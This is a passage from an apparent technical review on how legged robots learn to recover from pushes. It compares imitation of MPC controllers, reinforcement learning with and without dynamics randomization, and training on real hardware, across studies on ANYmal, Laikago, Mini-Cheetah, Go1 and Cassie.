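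## Copying controllers that were never trained by reinforcement learning

A network that copies an MPC controller gets no labels from an RL-trained policy, so if it recovers from disturbances, RL can't be the reason. This makes MPC a better expert for ruling out RL as the cause than the RL teachers in the ANYmal and humanoid studies.

MPC still optimizes outcomes, though. Youm, Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Imitating and Finetuning Model Predictive Control for Robust and Symmetric Quadrupedal Locomotion*, built an expert for the Mini-Cheetah quadruped that chooses foot forces by minimizing the sum, over the next 26 steps of 0.01 s, of

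‖predicted state − desired state‖_Q + ‖foot forces‖_R

where Q and R set how much each error and each force counts. This resembles the x² + u² of the balancing problem with more variables, and it looks only 0.26 s ahead, which is one cycle of the robot's gait. Copying such an expert can therefore separate RL from exposure, but it can't separate optimization from exposure.

An expert that uses no optimization would have to be a person or a hand-written rule. Youm and colleagues' controller contains one such rule, the Raibert heuristic, which it uses to place the feet. In its usual form, the heuristic moves the landing point by half the stance time multiplied by the body's speed, plus a correction for any error in speed. With the controller's stance time of 0.13 s, a shove that adds 0.5 m/s moves the next foothold by at least 3 cm.

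### Copying through the controller's own cost

Carius, Farshidian and Hutter (2019), in *MPC-Net*, trained a network to replace the MPC on ANYmal. They didn't use a cloning loss. For each recorded state, the MPC solver supplies the slope of V, the lowest future cost it expects from that state. Training then minimizes a quantity called the control Hamiltonian:

H = immediate cost of the action + (slope of V) × (rate of change of the state under that action)

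The immediate cost includes penalties for breaking physical constraints, such as pushing with a foot that is in the air. The network outputs its own action without ever being given the MPC's, and the loss depends on where the network's action would take the robot.

In the balancing problem, the equivalent loss for a correction u at lean x is

x² + u² + 1.952(1.2x + u)²

which exceeds its minimum by 2.952(u − best u)². With a single control, this is the cloning loss multiplied by a constant. ANYmal's model has 24 controls, so an error in one combination of them can cost more than an equally large error in another.

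Carius and colleagues exposed the network to off-nominal states without using RL. They started runs from random states and gradually handed control from the MPC to the network during data collection, much as in DAgger. They also sampled extra states around each point on the MPC's path, with a spread that matched typical disturbances. These extra states required no further optimization because the solver's solution is approximately valid nearby. All the data amounted to less than ten minutes of walking.

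When Carius and colleagues left the extra states out of the training data, the policy overreacted to small deviations and the real robot oscillated. Only the policy trained with the extra states could stabilize ANYmal when its state estimates were noisy. Both policies had the same expert and loss, so the difference came from which states the data covered. However, the hardware evidence is a video rather than a count of falls, and it covers sensor noise but not pushes.

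Carius and colleagues note that their policy can't outperform the MPC, because it minimizes the same cost function and has nothing to learn from in situations where the solver fails. Its advantage is speed, since the network takes about 0.125 ms to produce an action, while an MPC update takes 38 ms.

*Imitation Learning from MPC for Quadrupedal Multi-Gait Control* (Reske, Carius and colleagues, 2021) measures how much of the expert's robustness the copy keeps. It compares its improved version of MPC-Net with the MPC expert and a behavior-cloning baseline. Each controller had to walk the robot forward for up to 20 seconds, 50 times per terrain. The training data included no rough ground.

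| Roughness setting | MPC, average survival | MPC-Net, average survival | Behavior cloning, average survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (flat) | 20.0 s | 20.0 s | 20.0 s |
| 4 | 19.2 s | 18.9 s | 6.8 s |
| 8 | 12.2 s | 10.6 s | 2.6 s |

MPC-Net lasted almost as long as the MPC. On the roughest ground the gap was 1.6 s, but survival times varied by about 6 s from run to run, so the gap could be due to chance. The comparison slightly favors MPC-Net, because Reske and colleagues simulated the MPC at 400 updates per second to produce the training data but tested it at 40, a rate ANYmal's onboard computer can achieve.

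The cloning result is hard to reconcile with the exposure view. The only change Reske and colleagues describe for this baseline is replacing the Hamiltonian with the squared difference from the MPC's commands. The clone used the same expert and gathered states in the same way, yet it lost most of the robustness. It also failed from some of the harder starting states during training, so unfamiliar ground wasn't its only problem. The Hamiltonian loss took consequences into account, which fits the outcome view, although it got them from a model instead of from trial and error.

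Reske and colleagues say that the effects are hard to isolate, but suggest that the constraints in the Hamiltonian made the difference. Similarly, the clones in the earlier study by Carius and colleagues learned to balance in a simplified model that let them break the contact rules, but tended to fall after a few steps in a physics simulator that enforced them. This weakness may be specific to networks that output contact forces, because a network that outputs joint targets can't command a force from a foot in mid-air. In both studies, a model-based controller converted the network's output into torques, so the network didn't keep the robot upright on its own.

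*End-to-End Multi-Task Policy Learning from NMPC for Quadruped Locomotion* (2025) describes a single network that learns several gaits by imitating a nonlinear MPC.

### Three ways to collect an MPC's corrections

*Safe Learning of Locomotion Skills from MPC* (Pua and Khadiv, 2024) compared three ways of collecting corrections from the same expert. The experiments simulated Solo12, a small quadruped, trotting at up to 0.3 m/s. The networks output joint targets, and training minimized the absolute difference between these and the expert's.

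- Behavior cloning used up to 400 runs of three seconds each, with the MPC always in control.
- LocoDAGGER, their version of DAgger, switched at random between the MPC and the student, and multiplied the MPC's share of control by 0.5 or 0.8 each round. Pua and Khadiv then picked about five states from each run and recorded the MPC for one second from each of them.
- LocoSafeDAGGER let the student control the robot until it left a safe range, for example by rolling or pitching more than 25 degrees. The MPC then took over, normally for at least two seconds, and only its actions entered the dataset.

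The two DAgger variants therefore record the expert recovering the robot from unsafe states, whereas standard DAgger records only what the expert would have done. LocoSafeDAGGER also kept the robot safer. After the first round, fewer than 5 percent of its training runs failed, and the MPC was in control about 10 percent of the time.

All three methods started their runs from perturbed states, so even the cloning data included some recoveries. In tests from perturbed starts, a policy succeeded if the robot stayed up for five seconds and kept stepping for at least two thirds of that time. The success rates of cloning, LocoSafeDAGGER and LocoDAGGER with a factor of 0.5 all levelled off just below 90 percent. LocoDAGGER with a factor of 0.8 produced less robust policies. Pua and Khadiv suggest that the MPC intervened so often that the student rarely reached new states.

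They also pushed the robot from eight directions and recorded the largest impulse it survived at least 80 percent of the time. Cloning did worst in this test, and LocoSafeDAGGER did slightly better than LocoDAGGER in most directions. None of the methods collected data with pushes.

So cloning did about as well as the DAgger variants on the kind of disturbance in its data but worse on another kind, for which the student's own mistakes had given the DAgger variants more relevant examples. The exposure view predicts this, and neither the students nor their expert learned from a reward. The test is modest, though, because Pua and Khadiv trained three times per method, used the best policy from each method in the push trials, and gave every policy perfect knowledge of the robot's state. They leave the comparison with RL policies to future work.

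### Fine-tuning an MPC clone with RL

Youm and colleagues did make that comparison, on the Mini-Cheetah. Their MPC outputs torques, so they first converted these into joint targets by rearranging the PD formula:

target angle = measured angle + (torque + 0.4 × joint speed) / 17

A torque of 3.4 N·m on a motionless joint, for example, becomes a target 0.2 radians from the measured angle. They then used DAgger to train a clone on flat ground. Each round added ten runs of up to four seconds, which the MPC labeled. The whole stage used fewer than 400,000 samples.

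They then trained the clone with PPO on rough ground, steps and cliffs that became harder over time. They also randomized sensor noise, motor friction, PD gains, ground friction and a delay of up to 10 ms. The reward favored following the commanded speed and penalized unnecessary motion and high torque. A second version added a reward for keeping to the MPC's contact schedule, which sets when each foot is on the ground. Small policy updates helped preserve the gait the clone had learned.

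For comparison, Youm and colleagues also trained policies from scratch with the same rewards and terrain curriculum but more exploration. On the real robot, they tried each step height ten times. They also tested each controller at 1 m/s on a whiteboard covered in boric acid powder, with a friction coefficient of 0.22.

| Controller | 2.5 cm step | 5 cm step | 7.5 cm step | Slippery board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
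| MPC tuned for the real robot | 100% | 100% | 0% | Failed |
| DAgger clone | 100% | 0% | 0% | Failed |
| Clone, then RL | 100% | 100% | 60% | Crossed |
| RL from scratch | 100% | 100% | 60% | Crossed |
| Clone, then RL with contact reward | 100% | 100% | 90% | Crossed |
| RL from scratch with contact reward | 100% | 100% | 80% | Failed |

The MPC in the table is a different controller from the one the clone copied. The copied MPC took about 12 ms per calculation, too slow for control at 100 Hz, so Youm and colleagues used another MPC on hardware. We therefore can't tell from the clone's failure on the 5 cm step how much robustness it lost in copying.

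The clone had copied a controller that wasn't very robust itself. In simulation, the original MPC expert and the clone both fell sooner than the RL policies on rough, slippery and moving ground. Youm and colleagues report that even on flat ground, with changing speed commands, the MPC and the clone fell in 12 percent of tests, while the fine-tuned policies and those trained from scratch never fell.

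The RL stage clearly helped, but the improvement can't be credited to reward alone, because the clone had trained only on flat ground while the fine-tuned policy had also trained on difficult terrain with randomized physics. To isolate the effect of reward, Youm and colleagues would have needed to train another DAgger clone on the same terrain with the same randomization.

That clone would probably have had trouble too. Its labels would have come from an MPC that did worse than the RL policies on rough ground, partly because it used a fixed contact schedule and a fixed path for each swinging foot. So the result fits the argument that RL can find responses no expert demonstrates. But RL found them on terrain the actual clone was never trained on, and a better MPC might have supplied them as labels.

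Starting from a clone made little difference to robustness, though ten trials per step height are too few to distinguish 90 percent from 80. The main benefits were faster training (about 2,000 rounds instead of 4,000) and a more efficient gait. With the simpler reward, the policy trained from scratch hopped lopsidedly and used about three times as much energy per unit distance as the fine-tuned policy.

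RL training didn't guarantee success on the steps either. Youm and colleagues also tested an earlier RL controller by Ji and others (2022), which had a more elaborate, nine-term reward. It crossed the slippery board but, like the clone, cleared the 2.5 cm step every time and failed every attempt at the 5 cm step.

### Using MPC as the reward

Youm and colleagues used MPC for labels and then switched to a reward for performing the task. Miller and colleagues instead built the reward itself from MPC, in a method they call MIMOC. They recorded a simulated Mini-Cheetah for 60 seconds while an MPC-based controller walked it over flat ground, one direction at a time. They then used PPO to train a policy to match the recording. The reward had separate terms for joint angles, speeds and torques, the motion of the trunk, and the position and speed of the feet. Each term had the form

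exp( −(2 × error / range)² )

where the range is the difference between the largest and smallest values in the recording. An error of half the range earns 37 percent of the maximum, and an error of the full range earns 2 percent. While the robot takes a step far outside its normal gait, it therefore earns almost nothing for foot position. A fall ends the episode and all further reward, so a step that prevents one should still pay off overall, but PPO has to discover it first.

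The pushes in training apparently didn't teach MIMOC's policy to handle large deviations, since it took no recovery steps after them. Miller and colleagues call its recovery "only reactive". MIMOC was trained with both RL and disturbed states, so combining the two isn't enough to produce every kind of recovery.

In one simulated test, MIMOC outperformed the MPC-based controller it imitated, but only at the lower friction levels. Miller and colleagues commanded the robot to turn faster and faster until it fell, on ground with friction coefficients from 0.05 to 0.4. MIMOC tolerated faster turns than the controller below 0.25 and slower turns above 0.25. Its training had never included friction below 0.5. Rewarding a policy for matching a controller's motions can thus produce a policy that is more robust than the controller in some conditions, though reward and randomization again varied together.

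Lee and colleagues argue that similar-looking motion isn't enough for recovery, and their ADP method rewards suitable momentum and contact forces. MIMOC's reward included joint torques, but only those of undisturbed walking.

Miller and colleagues suggested using MIMOC as a starting point for ordinary RL with more randomization. Youm and colleagues did something similar with their clone. *MPC-Injection* (2026) also combines the two approaches by biasing off-policy RL towards a controller's behavior.

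### Small corrections around a repeating gait

A robot that absorbs small pushes without changing its steps is making corrections around its usual gait. In *Learning Quadruped Walking from Seconds of Demonstration*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) analyzed how much data a network needs to learn such corrections. Their demonstrators were RL policies, so the experiments don't show what copying can achieve without RL. The analysis doesn't depend on how the expert was made, so it would also apply to an MPC with a steady gait.

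In steady walking, the robot's joint angles and velocities repeat with every stride. Such a repeating path is called a limit cycle. To study its stability, we can look at the robot once per stride, for example whenever the left front foot lands. The return map is the function that takes the robot's state at one landing and gives its state at the next. On the limit cycle, the two states are the same. For a small deviation ξ from that state,

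ξₖ₊₁ = Aξₖ

where A is a matrix. The gait is stable if all the eigenvalues of A, which measure how much deviations grow or shrink per stride, are smaller than 1 in size. If the largest is 0.6, a 2 cm deviation shrinks to about 0.16 cm in five strides. If it is 1.1, the deviation grows by about 10 percent per stride until the robot falls or the approximation breaks down.

Footfalls complicate this, because the robot's velocity changes abruptly when a foot hits the ground. Zhang and colleagues deal with them by using one linear approximation before the impact, another after it, and a third matrix for the jump between them. Multiplying all the matrices for one stride gives A. They conclude that near the gait, the expert's corrections should be approximately linear, as in the balancing problem:

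change in action = −K × deviation

They also argue that only a few contact events per stride are critical for stability, and that a few seconds of walking include enough repetitions of each. The number of examples needed at each event depends on the number of entries in K, not on the size of the network. K has 432 entries (36 position and velocity variables times 12 motors), while the networks they trained have more than 32,000 weights.

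This estimate holds only if the examples vary in every direction around the limit cycle, a condition that matters for the exposure view. The number of examples required is inversely proportional to the variance in the direction where they vary least. If an expert repeated its gait exactly, that variance would be zero and no amount of data would be enough, just as the gain in the balancing problem could not be learned from recordings at x = 0. A few seconds of data can be enough only because real strides differ slightly, so the demonstrations already contain small disturbances.

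Ordinary cloning may still fail to learn the right corrections from so little data, so Zhang and colleagues add a second loss term that compares pairs of neighboring states. If two small changes in state cause the expert to adjust its action in similar directions, the term trains the network's last hidden layer to change in similar directions too. This constrains how the network responds between the recorded states, whereas cloning only matches the expert's actions at those states.

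For the hardware tests, Zhang and colleagues recorded a real Unitree Go2 on flat indoor ground, using at most two five-second demonstrations per task. The resulting policies walked forward at up to 1.0 m/s, sideways at up to 0.7 m/s and backward at 0.7 m/s, and were also tried on bricks and grass. A cloned policy trained on the same data failed to walk. In simulation, both kinds of policy were trained on a single demonstration on flat ground, and those with the extra term kept walking on ground too rough for the clones.

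Both kinds of policy were trained on the same recorded states and labels, without a reward. The difference came from how the network generalized between examples. A clone can therefore be fragile because of a poor fit as well as a lack of disturbed states in its training data, which is another reason to be cautious in interpreting results where a clone does worse than an RL policy.

Zhang and colleagues don't report measured pushes or success rates for the hardware tests. Their linear analysis also assumes small deviations and a fixed order of footfalls, so it doesn't cover a robot that has to put a foot down out of order to avoid falling.

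## Reinforcement learning with the randomization removed

If legged robots get their robustness from deliberate disturbances during training, a policy trained with the same kind of reward but without those disturbances should be fragile. Xie and colleagues tested this in 2020 by training policies for Unitree's Laikago quadruped with PPO but without dynamics randomization, pushes or slopes. An earlier team had randomized the dynamics for similar gaits on the same robot, but its policies still needed further adaptation on the hardware before they worked.

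### Laikago policies trained without disturbances

The reward compared the robot's motion with a crude reference in which the feet rise and fall along sine curves and the body moves at constant speed. At each step the robot earned

0.4 × joint term + 0.3 × position term + 0.3 × orientation term

None of the terms concerns pushes. Each equals 1 for a perfect match and falls towards 0 as the error grows. For example, the position term is exp(−distance²), so a robot half a metre off its path still receives 78 percent of the maximum.

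The policy was a small network that received only the current state and produced a correction to the reference joint angles. Training one policy took 6 to 8 hours and up to 240 million steps, or about 70 days of simulated walking.

Xie and colleagues then increased one disturbance at a time until the robot could no longer stay balanced for 10 seconds, whether or not it followed its commanded speed. In the push test, they applied a constant sideways force for 5 seconds. Averaged over three policies per gait, the limit was 50 N for trotting, in which diagonal legs move together, and 43 N for pacing, in which the legs on each side move together. For a robot of roughly 25 kg, 50 N is a fifth of its weight, or about gravity's sideways pull on a 12-degree slope. These limits can't be compared directly with the 0.1-second shoves in other studies, because a steady force gives the robot time to settle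 into a leaning stance.

The policies also walked on the real robot without adaptation. To limit damage, Xie and colleagues tested only one policy per gait on it. Both policies tolerated 16 ms of added delay, close to the 17 ms in simulation. The trotting robot carried 10 kg, about as much as in simulation, but the pacing robot carried 8 kg instead of 20. Both could climb slopes of only 4 degrees, compared with 11 and 13 in simulation. The team also pushed the real robot, and it kept its balance, but they had no equipment to apply a known force, so the figures of 50 and 43 N come only from simulation.

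### Adding randomization to weaker designs

To find out why the earlier team's policies had failed, Xie and colleagues recreated two of its design choices: leaving the body's velocity out of the policy's input, and using stiffer joints, with a proportional gain of 160 instead of 40. They trained each weaker design with and without randomization of mass (±20 percent), inertia (±50 percent), joint stiffness and delay (up to 20 ms).

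| Policy | Sideways push | Added mass | Delay | Uphill slope | Worked on the real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pace, standard design | 43 N | 20 kg | 17 ms | 13° | Yes |
| Pace, no velocity input | 22 N | 18 kg | 12 ms | 4° | No |
| Pace, no velocity input, randomized | 13 N | 9 kg | 38 ms | 4° | No |
| Trot, standard design | 50 N | 9 kg | 17 ms | 11° | Yes |
| Trot, stiff joints | 18 N | 18 kg | 17 ms | 10° | No |
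| Trot, stiff joints, randomized | 12 N | 8 kg | 41 ms | 12° | No |

Randomization clearly improved only the tolerance to delay. It didn't help the robot carry more weight, although mass was randomized. The table averages three policies per setting, and in some settings the three differed widely. For the stiff trot, push tolerance was 18 ± 6 N without randomization and 12 ± 8 N with it, so the drop may be due to chance. But there is no sign that randomization helped with pushes.

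Randomization did work when Xie and colleagues used it to address a particular weakness. They trained another policy while varying only the delay, between 0 and 20 ms. It tolerated 32 ms, both in simulation and on the robot, compared with 17 ms for a policy trained without delay. The Laikago didn't need this extra tolerance, since its actual delay was usually below 4 ms. Randomizing all the listed parameters, however, lowered the top speed of the standard trot from 1.1 to 0.9 m/s.

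Xie and colleagues report the speed of the standard trot trained with randomization but not the largest push it survived. They also don't report results for a standard policy trained with pushes, which might have survived pushes well above 50 N.

### Velocity feedback and joint stiffness

These experiments support a third explanation, that robustness depends on what the policy can sense and how its commands reach the legs. Leaving out the velocity input cut the pacing robot's push tolerance from 43 to 22 N, and stiffening the joints cut the trotting robot's from 50 to 18 N. Both changes affected push tolerance more than adding randomization did.

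A sideways push first changes the body's sideways velocity. The joint and orientation readings contain some information about that velocity, but evidently too little for this policy. On the real robot, the pacing policies without velocity input often fell sideways. When Xie and colleagues added sideways pushes to the training, the policies still failed in much the same way.

This last result fits the exposure view and the outcome view equally poorly, because disturbed states in training brought no visible benefit and the reward didn't produce the missing correction. The best correction depended on something the policy couldn't sense well. A history of sensor readings might have supplied that information, as it did for the humanoid student that Carroll and colleagues trained without velocity measurements.

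Stiffness matters most when a foot lands earlier or later than expected. If the ground stops a joint short of its target, a gain of 160 produces four times the torque of a gain of 40. The soft joint gives way, so its target mainly sets a force, while the stiff joint pushes the leg toward its planned position. Xie and colleagues saw the stiff robot occasionally kick a foot backward before it had landed, because the policy was moving the foot as if it were already on the ground. They offer this difference between force-like and position-like control as a hypothesis, supported by recordings of how closely the joints followed their targets.

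In *A Walk in the Park*, Smith, Kostrikov and Levine (2022) found that similar settings affected whether a simulated Unitree A1 could learn to walk. With a damping gain of 1, training was unstable, and with a gain of 20, the robot couldn't reach its target speed, so they chose 10. They also limited the joint targets to within 0.2 to 0.4 radians of a default pose. Without those limits, the policy made no progress.

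Even with good sensing and soft joints, a robot had to learn in training where to step to correct itself, so this explanation supplements the other two. Comparing two robustly trained policies can still be misleading if one runs on a robot with better sensors or softer joints.

### Exploration noise as a hidden perturbation

The Laikago policies trained without deliberate disturbances, but PPO still disturbed their walking by adding random noise to every action. The noise had a fixed standard deviation of e⁻²·⁵, or about 0.082 radian (5 degrees). At a gain of 40, that changes the torque at each joint by about 3.3 N·m, with a new random value about 40 times a second. In the one-dimensional balancing problem, noise of this kind was enough for RL to learn a correction from rest.

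Xie and colleagues credit this noise for abilities they never trained. An operator could steer the real robot sideways by adding a false offset to its velocity estimate. If the estimate wrongly showed a drift to the left, the policy moved the robot to the right until the estimate returned to zero. Xie and colleagues explain that random actions had led the policy into similar states during training. They don't make the same claim about pushes, but the correction is closely related, since a robot pushed to the left also has to cancel a leftward velocity.

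If exposure alone explains robustness, such a policy should fail under disturbances much larger than those the noise caused. A rough calculation suggests that the 50 N test force was larger. If the foot is 0.4 m below the hip, 3.3 N·m at the hip gives about 8 N sideways at the foot, or about 12 N for the two feet that support a trot. The noise also changes direction at random, whereas the test force pushed the same way for 5 seconds.

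That result supports the outcome view less than it appears to, for two reasons. Stumbles and falls early in training produced much larger deviations than the noise alone would cause. A small network may also extend a correction learned from small deviations to larger ones, as the linear policy did in the balancing problem. To settle the question, someone would have to record how fast and how far the simulated robots tipped during training and compare that with how a 50 N push tips them.

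*Learning Bipedal Robot Locomotion from Human Movement* (Taylor, Bashkirov and colleagues, 2021) provides further evidence that exploration noise acts as a perturbation. The team trained a humanoid 30 cm tall and found that adding noise at every step made it fall so often that it struggled to learn, so they added noise to only a fraction of the actions. When they went back to noise at every step, the robot learned more conservative movements, much as the randomized Laikago policies learned a slower trot.

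Their PPO policy learned how much exploration noise to use, and it used more when the simulated physics varied more. Removing randomization from such a system therefore also reduces the noise, which complicates ablation studies. Xie and colleagues avoided this problem by fixing the noise.

*Iterative Reinforcement Learning Based Design of Dynamic Locomotion Skills for Cassie* (2019) is another apparent counterexample to the need for disturbances. It describes policies that transferred to the real Cassie biped without dynamics randomization. Their training combined RL with "deterministic action stochastic state", which is essentially noise-injected cloning. Taylor and colleagues also point out that the demonstration on Cassie covered only one type of surface.

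### Studies in which randomization mattered

Taylor and colleagues tested randomization on their real 1.5 kg robot. In training, they varied the ground's friction and softness and the motors' backlash (slack that lets a joint's target change by up to 5 degrees before the joint moves). They also trained policies without all three variations, or without one at a time, and compared the policies on a hard whiteboard and on carpet.

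Without randomization in training, the robot became more likely to fall, especially when it balanced on carpet. Walking depended less on randomization. A walking policy trained without it started out stable but became more likely to fall as the walk continued, possibly because a walking robot gets a new foothold with each step, while a balancing robot has to keep correcting over the same sinking foot. Taylor and colleagues present these comparisons mainly on video, without counts of falls, and they didn't push the robot. If it began to fall, it continued the motion it had been told to perform.

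Speed can also make randomization more important. In *Robust High-speed Running for Quadruped Robots via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), policies were trained in one simulator and tested on 20-second runs in another. When training included only part of the dynamics randomization, the robot fell before the end of every run. Xie and colleagues, whose Laikago never exceeded 1.1 m/s, had expected transfer to be harder for running and jumping. *Reinforcement Learning for Versatile, Dynamic, and Robust Bipedal Locomotion Control* (2024) reports that varying the stiffness of Cassie's leg springs by 20 percent was important for transfer, particularly for running and jumping.

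In *Robust Reinforcement Learning-Based Locomotion for Resource-Constrained Quadrupeds with Exteroceptive Sensing*, Plozza, Apostol and colleagues (2025) used a Unitree Go1 with depth cameras that built a height map of the ground. They trained one policy with wide randomization and another with the narrower ranges used by Rudin and colleagues. The second policy learned faster and earned the most reward in simulation but performed poorly on real steps. Its higher reward doesn't mean it walked better in simulation, because each policy was scored in its own training conditions and the second policy's were easier.

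With wide randomization, the robot crossed every step up to 17.5 cm and succeeded at least 80 percent of the time at 22.5 cm. A policy trained without a shifting bias in the simulated height map scored almost as well in training but did worse on real steps, so errors in the map mattered as well as physics. The tests didn't include pushes. Plozza and colleagues also used soft joints, with a gain of 20, and cite Xie and colleagues to justify this.

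Rytz and colleagues randomized joint gains when training policies to control many different quadrupeds. On the real ANYmal, the two methods that drew gains from wide ranges produced safe walking, even with a 13 kg payload. Two other methods, which originally used either a formula based on the robot's mass or small variations around standard gains, could keep the robot standing but not walking. Rytz and colleagues conclude that gains need substantial randomization. However, the successful policies ran with damping gains of 0.5 or 1, while the two that failed ran with 5 and 2, so some of the difference could come from the damping on the robot instead of the variety in training.

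In their simulations, policies trained on narrow randomization ranges that widened as performance improved usually withstood pushes, slippery ground and added mass better than policies trained on the full range throughout.

A policy's memory may also determine whether randomization helps. The Laikago policies without velocity input acted only on current readings, so they needed one compromise for all versions of the robot, like the student without memory in the balancing problem. Plozza and colleagues gave their policy a 0.2-second history and an estimator for velocity, friction and foot contact. Without either one, training under wide randomization failed to give consistent performance. But a policy with memory can overfit to one simulator. In *Learning Memory-Based Control for Human-Scale Bipedal Locomotion* (2020), networks with memory transferred consistently to the real Cassie only if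 they had trained with randomized dynamics.

Recent humanoid papers generally keep randomization but report little about how much each part contributes. *CoRe-MoE* (2026) describes "moderate" variation of mass, friction, camera readings and commands, plus periodic outside forces. Seo and colleagues report that training on a mix of flat and rough ground stabilized walking on their real humanoids. *ReLoco* (2026) comes closest to the approach Xie and colleagues recommended. For a 64.5 kg humanoid, it first measures how the real motors behave, then randomizes the remaining uncertainty and treats delay separately. These papers describe current practice, so they can't show that a humanoid would fall without the randomization.

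### Robots trained without a simulator

A robot that learns entirely on hardware needs no dynamics randomization, because its training already uses the real motors and the real ground. *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports that a quadruped learned to walk this way in two hours, and presents this as the first deep RL on a real quadruped without any training in simulation. *RealAnt* (2020) describes a low-cost quadruped that needed about 10 minutes of experience per task. After learning on vinyl flooring, it also walked on cardboard and plastic, though its speed varied with friction.

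Smith and colleagues trained a real A1 in about 20 minutes on each of five surfaces, including a foam mattress, bark mulch and a hiking trail. They rewarded it for moving forward at the target speed, with a small penalty for turning. In early experiments, an unsuitable measure of speed had rewarded it for diving onto its head. After about 10 minutes of training on flat ground, the robot took large steps but couldn't balance. After 15 minutes, it moved more cautiously and stayed up.

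The robot's own random actions and falls put it in many states outside normal walking, although nobody pushed it deliberately. The training run took about 20,000 steps, one twelve-thousandth of the Laikago's simulated training. Smith and colleagues measured walking speed and did not report push tests. Their results therefore show that a robot can use RL to learn balance from its own mistakes, but not how hard a push it could then withstand.

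Wu, Escontrela and colleagues (2022) did push their A1 in *DayDreamer*. They trained it with Dreamer, an RL algorithm in which a network called a world model learns to predict the results of the robot's actions. The policy then trains on 16-step sequences predicted by the world model, each covering 0.8 seconds at the robot's control rate, and a critic estimates the reward that would come afterward. The robot started on its back and learned to roll over, stand up and walk in about an hour.

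Wu and colleagues then repeatedly knocked the robot over with a large pole while learning continued. Within 10 minutes it could withstand light pushes and quickly get back on its feet after hard ones. The first hour of training had already included a reward, exploration noise and many falls, yet the robot improved further once it was pushed. This fits the exposure view, with RL supplying the corrections. But the evidence is weak, because it comes from one training run, the forces weren't measured, and no comparison robot trained for the extra 10 minutes without being pushed. The robot had also learned to get up during the first hour, so the pushes may have mainly improved that skill rather than created it.

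### Why the results differ

The studies that removed or narrowed the randomization tested different robots on different problems.

| Study | Robot and task | Randomization removed or reduced | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | Laikago, trotting and pacing | All dynamics randomization | Walked on the real robot and survived pushes of 43 to 50 N in simulation |
| Taylor and colleagues | Small humanoid, balancing and walking | Backlash, friction and ground softness | More falls, especially when balancing on carpet |
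| *Robust High-speed Running* | Quadruped, fast running | Any part of the dynamics randomization | Always fell within 20 seconds in a second simulator |
| Plozza and colleagues | Go1, crossing steps | Wide ranges replaced with narrower ones | More reward in training, poor performance on real steps |
| Rytz and colleagues | ANYmal, walking on flat ground | Range of joint gains | Stood but could not keep walking |

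Much of the disagreement disappears if dynamics randomization mainly protects against errors in the simulator. For the Laikago, those errors were small. The manufacturer's figure for the body's mass was typically accurate to within 5 percent, and the policy tolerated more than four times the robot's usual delay without training on delay. By contrast, the small humanoid had slack in its motors and stood on carpet that gave way under its feet, and the Go1 relied on a height map that could drift away from the real ground. Without randomization, their simulators would have left out these problems.

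Only Xie and colleagues measured the largest push that a policy trained without randomization could survive. The other results in the table concern soft ground, fast running, steps or ordinary walking, and a policy could fail at any of these because its simulator was inaccurate, even if it recovered well from pushes. Randomizing one property also may not protect against changes in another. In the weaker Laikago designs, randomization more than doubled the delay the robot could tolerate but did not improve its resistance to pushes.

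## Recovery from disturbances absent from training

The outcome view predicts some recovery from disturbances outside the training range, whereas a simple exposure view predicts recovery only in states like those the policy trained in. Lee and colleagues' ANYmal crossed mud and snow after training that included slipping feet but no mud or snow. To interpret such a result, we need to know whether the new disturbance also put the robot in a new state.

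### Cassie trained on one task or many

In *Reinforcement Learning for Versatile, Dynamic, and Robust Bipedal Locomotion Control*, Li, Peng and colleagues directly tested how policies respond to unfamiliar disturbances. They used Cassie, a bipedal robot 1.1 m tall with a mass of 31 kg, and trained three kinds of policy for each of four skills: standing, walking, running and jumping.

- Single-task policies practised one command, which was to stand still, walk forward at 0.6 m/s, run at 3 m/s or jump on the spot. Training randomized the dynamics but included no pushes.
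- Push-trained policies practised the same command with the same randomized dynamics, and also received forces of up to 20 N and torques of up to 5 N·m at the pelvis.
- Versatile policies practised many commands with the same randomized dynamics and no pushes. A walking robot, for example, had to change its speed, direction, height and heading, with a new command every 1 to 15 seconds. The walking and running versions also learned to stop, stand and set off again.

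All the policies used the same kind of network, which takes in two seconds of sensor readings and past actions, and all trained until convergence. Li and colleagues then tested them in simulation under constant forces and with a shifted center of mass.

| Simulated test | Single-task | Push-trained | Versatile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking, 22 N sideways pull | Failed | Kept walking forward, drifted slightly | Stayed up, drifted far to the side |
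| Walking, mass shifted 8 cm back | Failed | Kept walking forward, more slowly | Stayed up by stepping backward |
| Running, 30 N forward push | Failed | Failed | Kept running |
| Running, mass shifted 8 cm forward | Failed | Failed | Kept running |
| Jumping, constant sideways force | Failed | Failed | Stayed up by jumping sideways |
| Jumping, mass shifted forward | Failed | Failed | Stayed up by jumping forward |

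The 22 N pull was only slightly stronger than the training pushes, but it was continuous, whereas those pushes lasted at most 3 seconds. The versatile policy had trained without any external forces. The 8 cm shift applied to the center of mass of every part of the robot. Training had shifted the pelvis's center of mass by up to 10 cm, but the other parts' by no more than 5 cm.

Li and colleagues argue that task randomization improves robustness more than perturbation training does, especially in running and jumping, but they say they are not arguing that perturbation training is inferior. Their push-trained walkers followed the command more accurately than the versatile ones, and they recommend adding pushes once a robot has learned varied tasks.

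The evidence for running and jumping is weaker than it appears in the table. Li and colleagues show image sequences of the tests but give no success rates. They also found that long pushes interfered with learning to run, and that pushes of any kind stopped the robot from learning to jump properly. The push-trained policies may therefore have failed because they had learned these skills badly.

### A standing robot that steps

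Li and colleagues also pushed the real Cassie forward at the pelvis while it was commanded to stand still. Under the two policies trained only to stand, the robot fell once it leaned beyond its feet, even though one of them had been trained with pushes. Under the versatile walking policy, the robot leaned, lifted a foot, took several steps forward and backward, and returned to standing, although the command never changed and the only reference motion was a standing pose. That policy's simulated training had included no pushes while the robot was learning to stand.

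After a sideways push, the robot stepped sideways and backward and lowered its body before standing up again. In another test, Li and colleagues pushed the robot backward at the top of a jump. It landed leaning back with its toes up, then hopped backward into a better position. The jumping policy had never trained with pushes either. MIMOC's policy had trained with pushes but took no recovery steps.

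The push-trained standing policy may have fallen because its training pushes were too weak to require a step. A steady 20 N force at a height of 0.9 m produces a moment of 18 N·m. Cassie weighs about 304 N, so it can balance this moment by shifting the pressure under its feet by

18 / 304 ≈ 0.06 m

That probably keeps the pressure within the length of the foot. The simulated robot could have survived most of its training without learning to step.

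### New disturbances and familiar states

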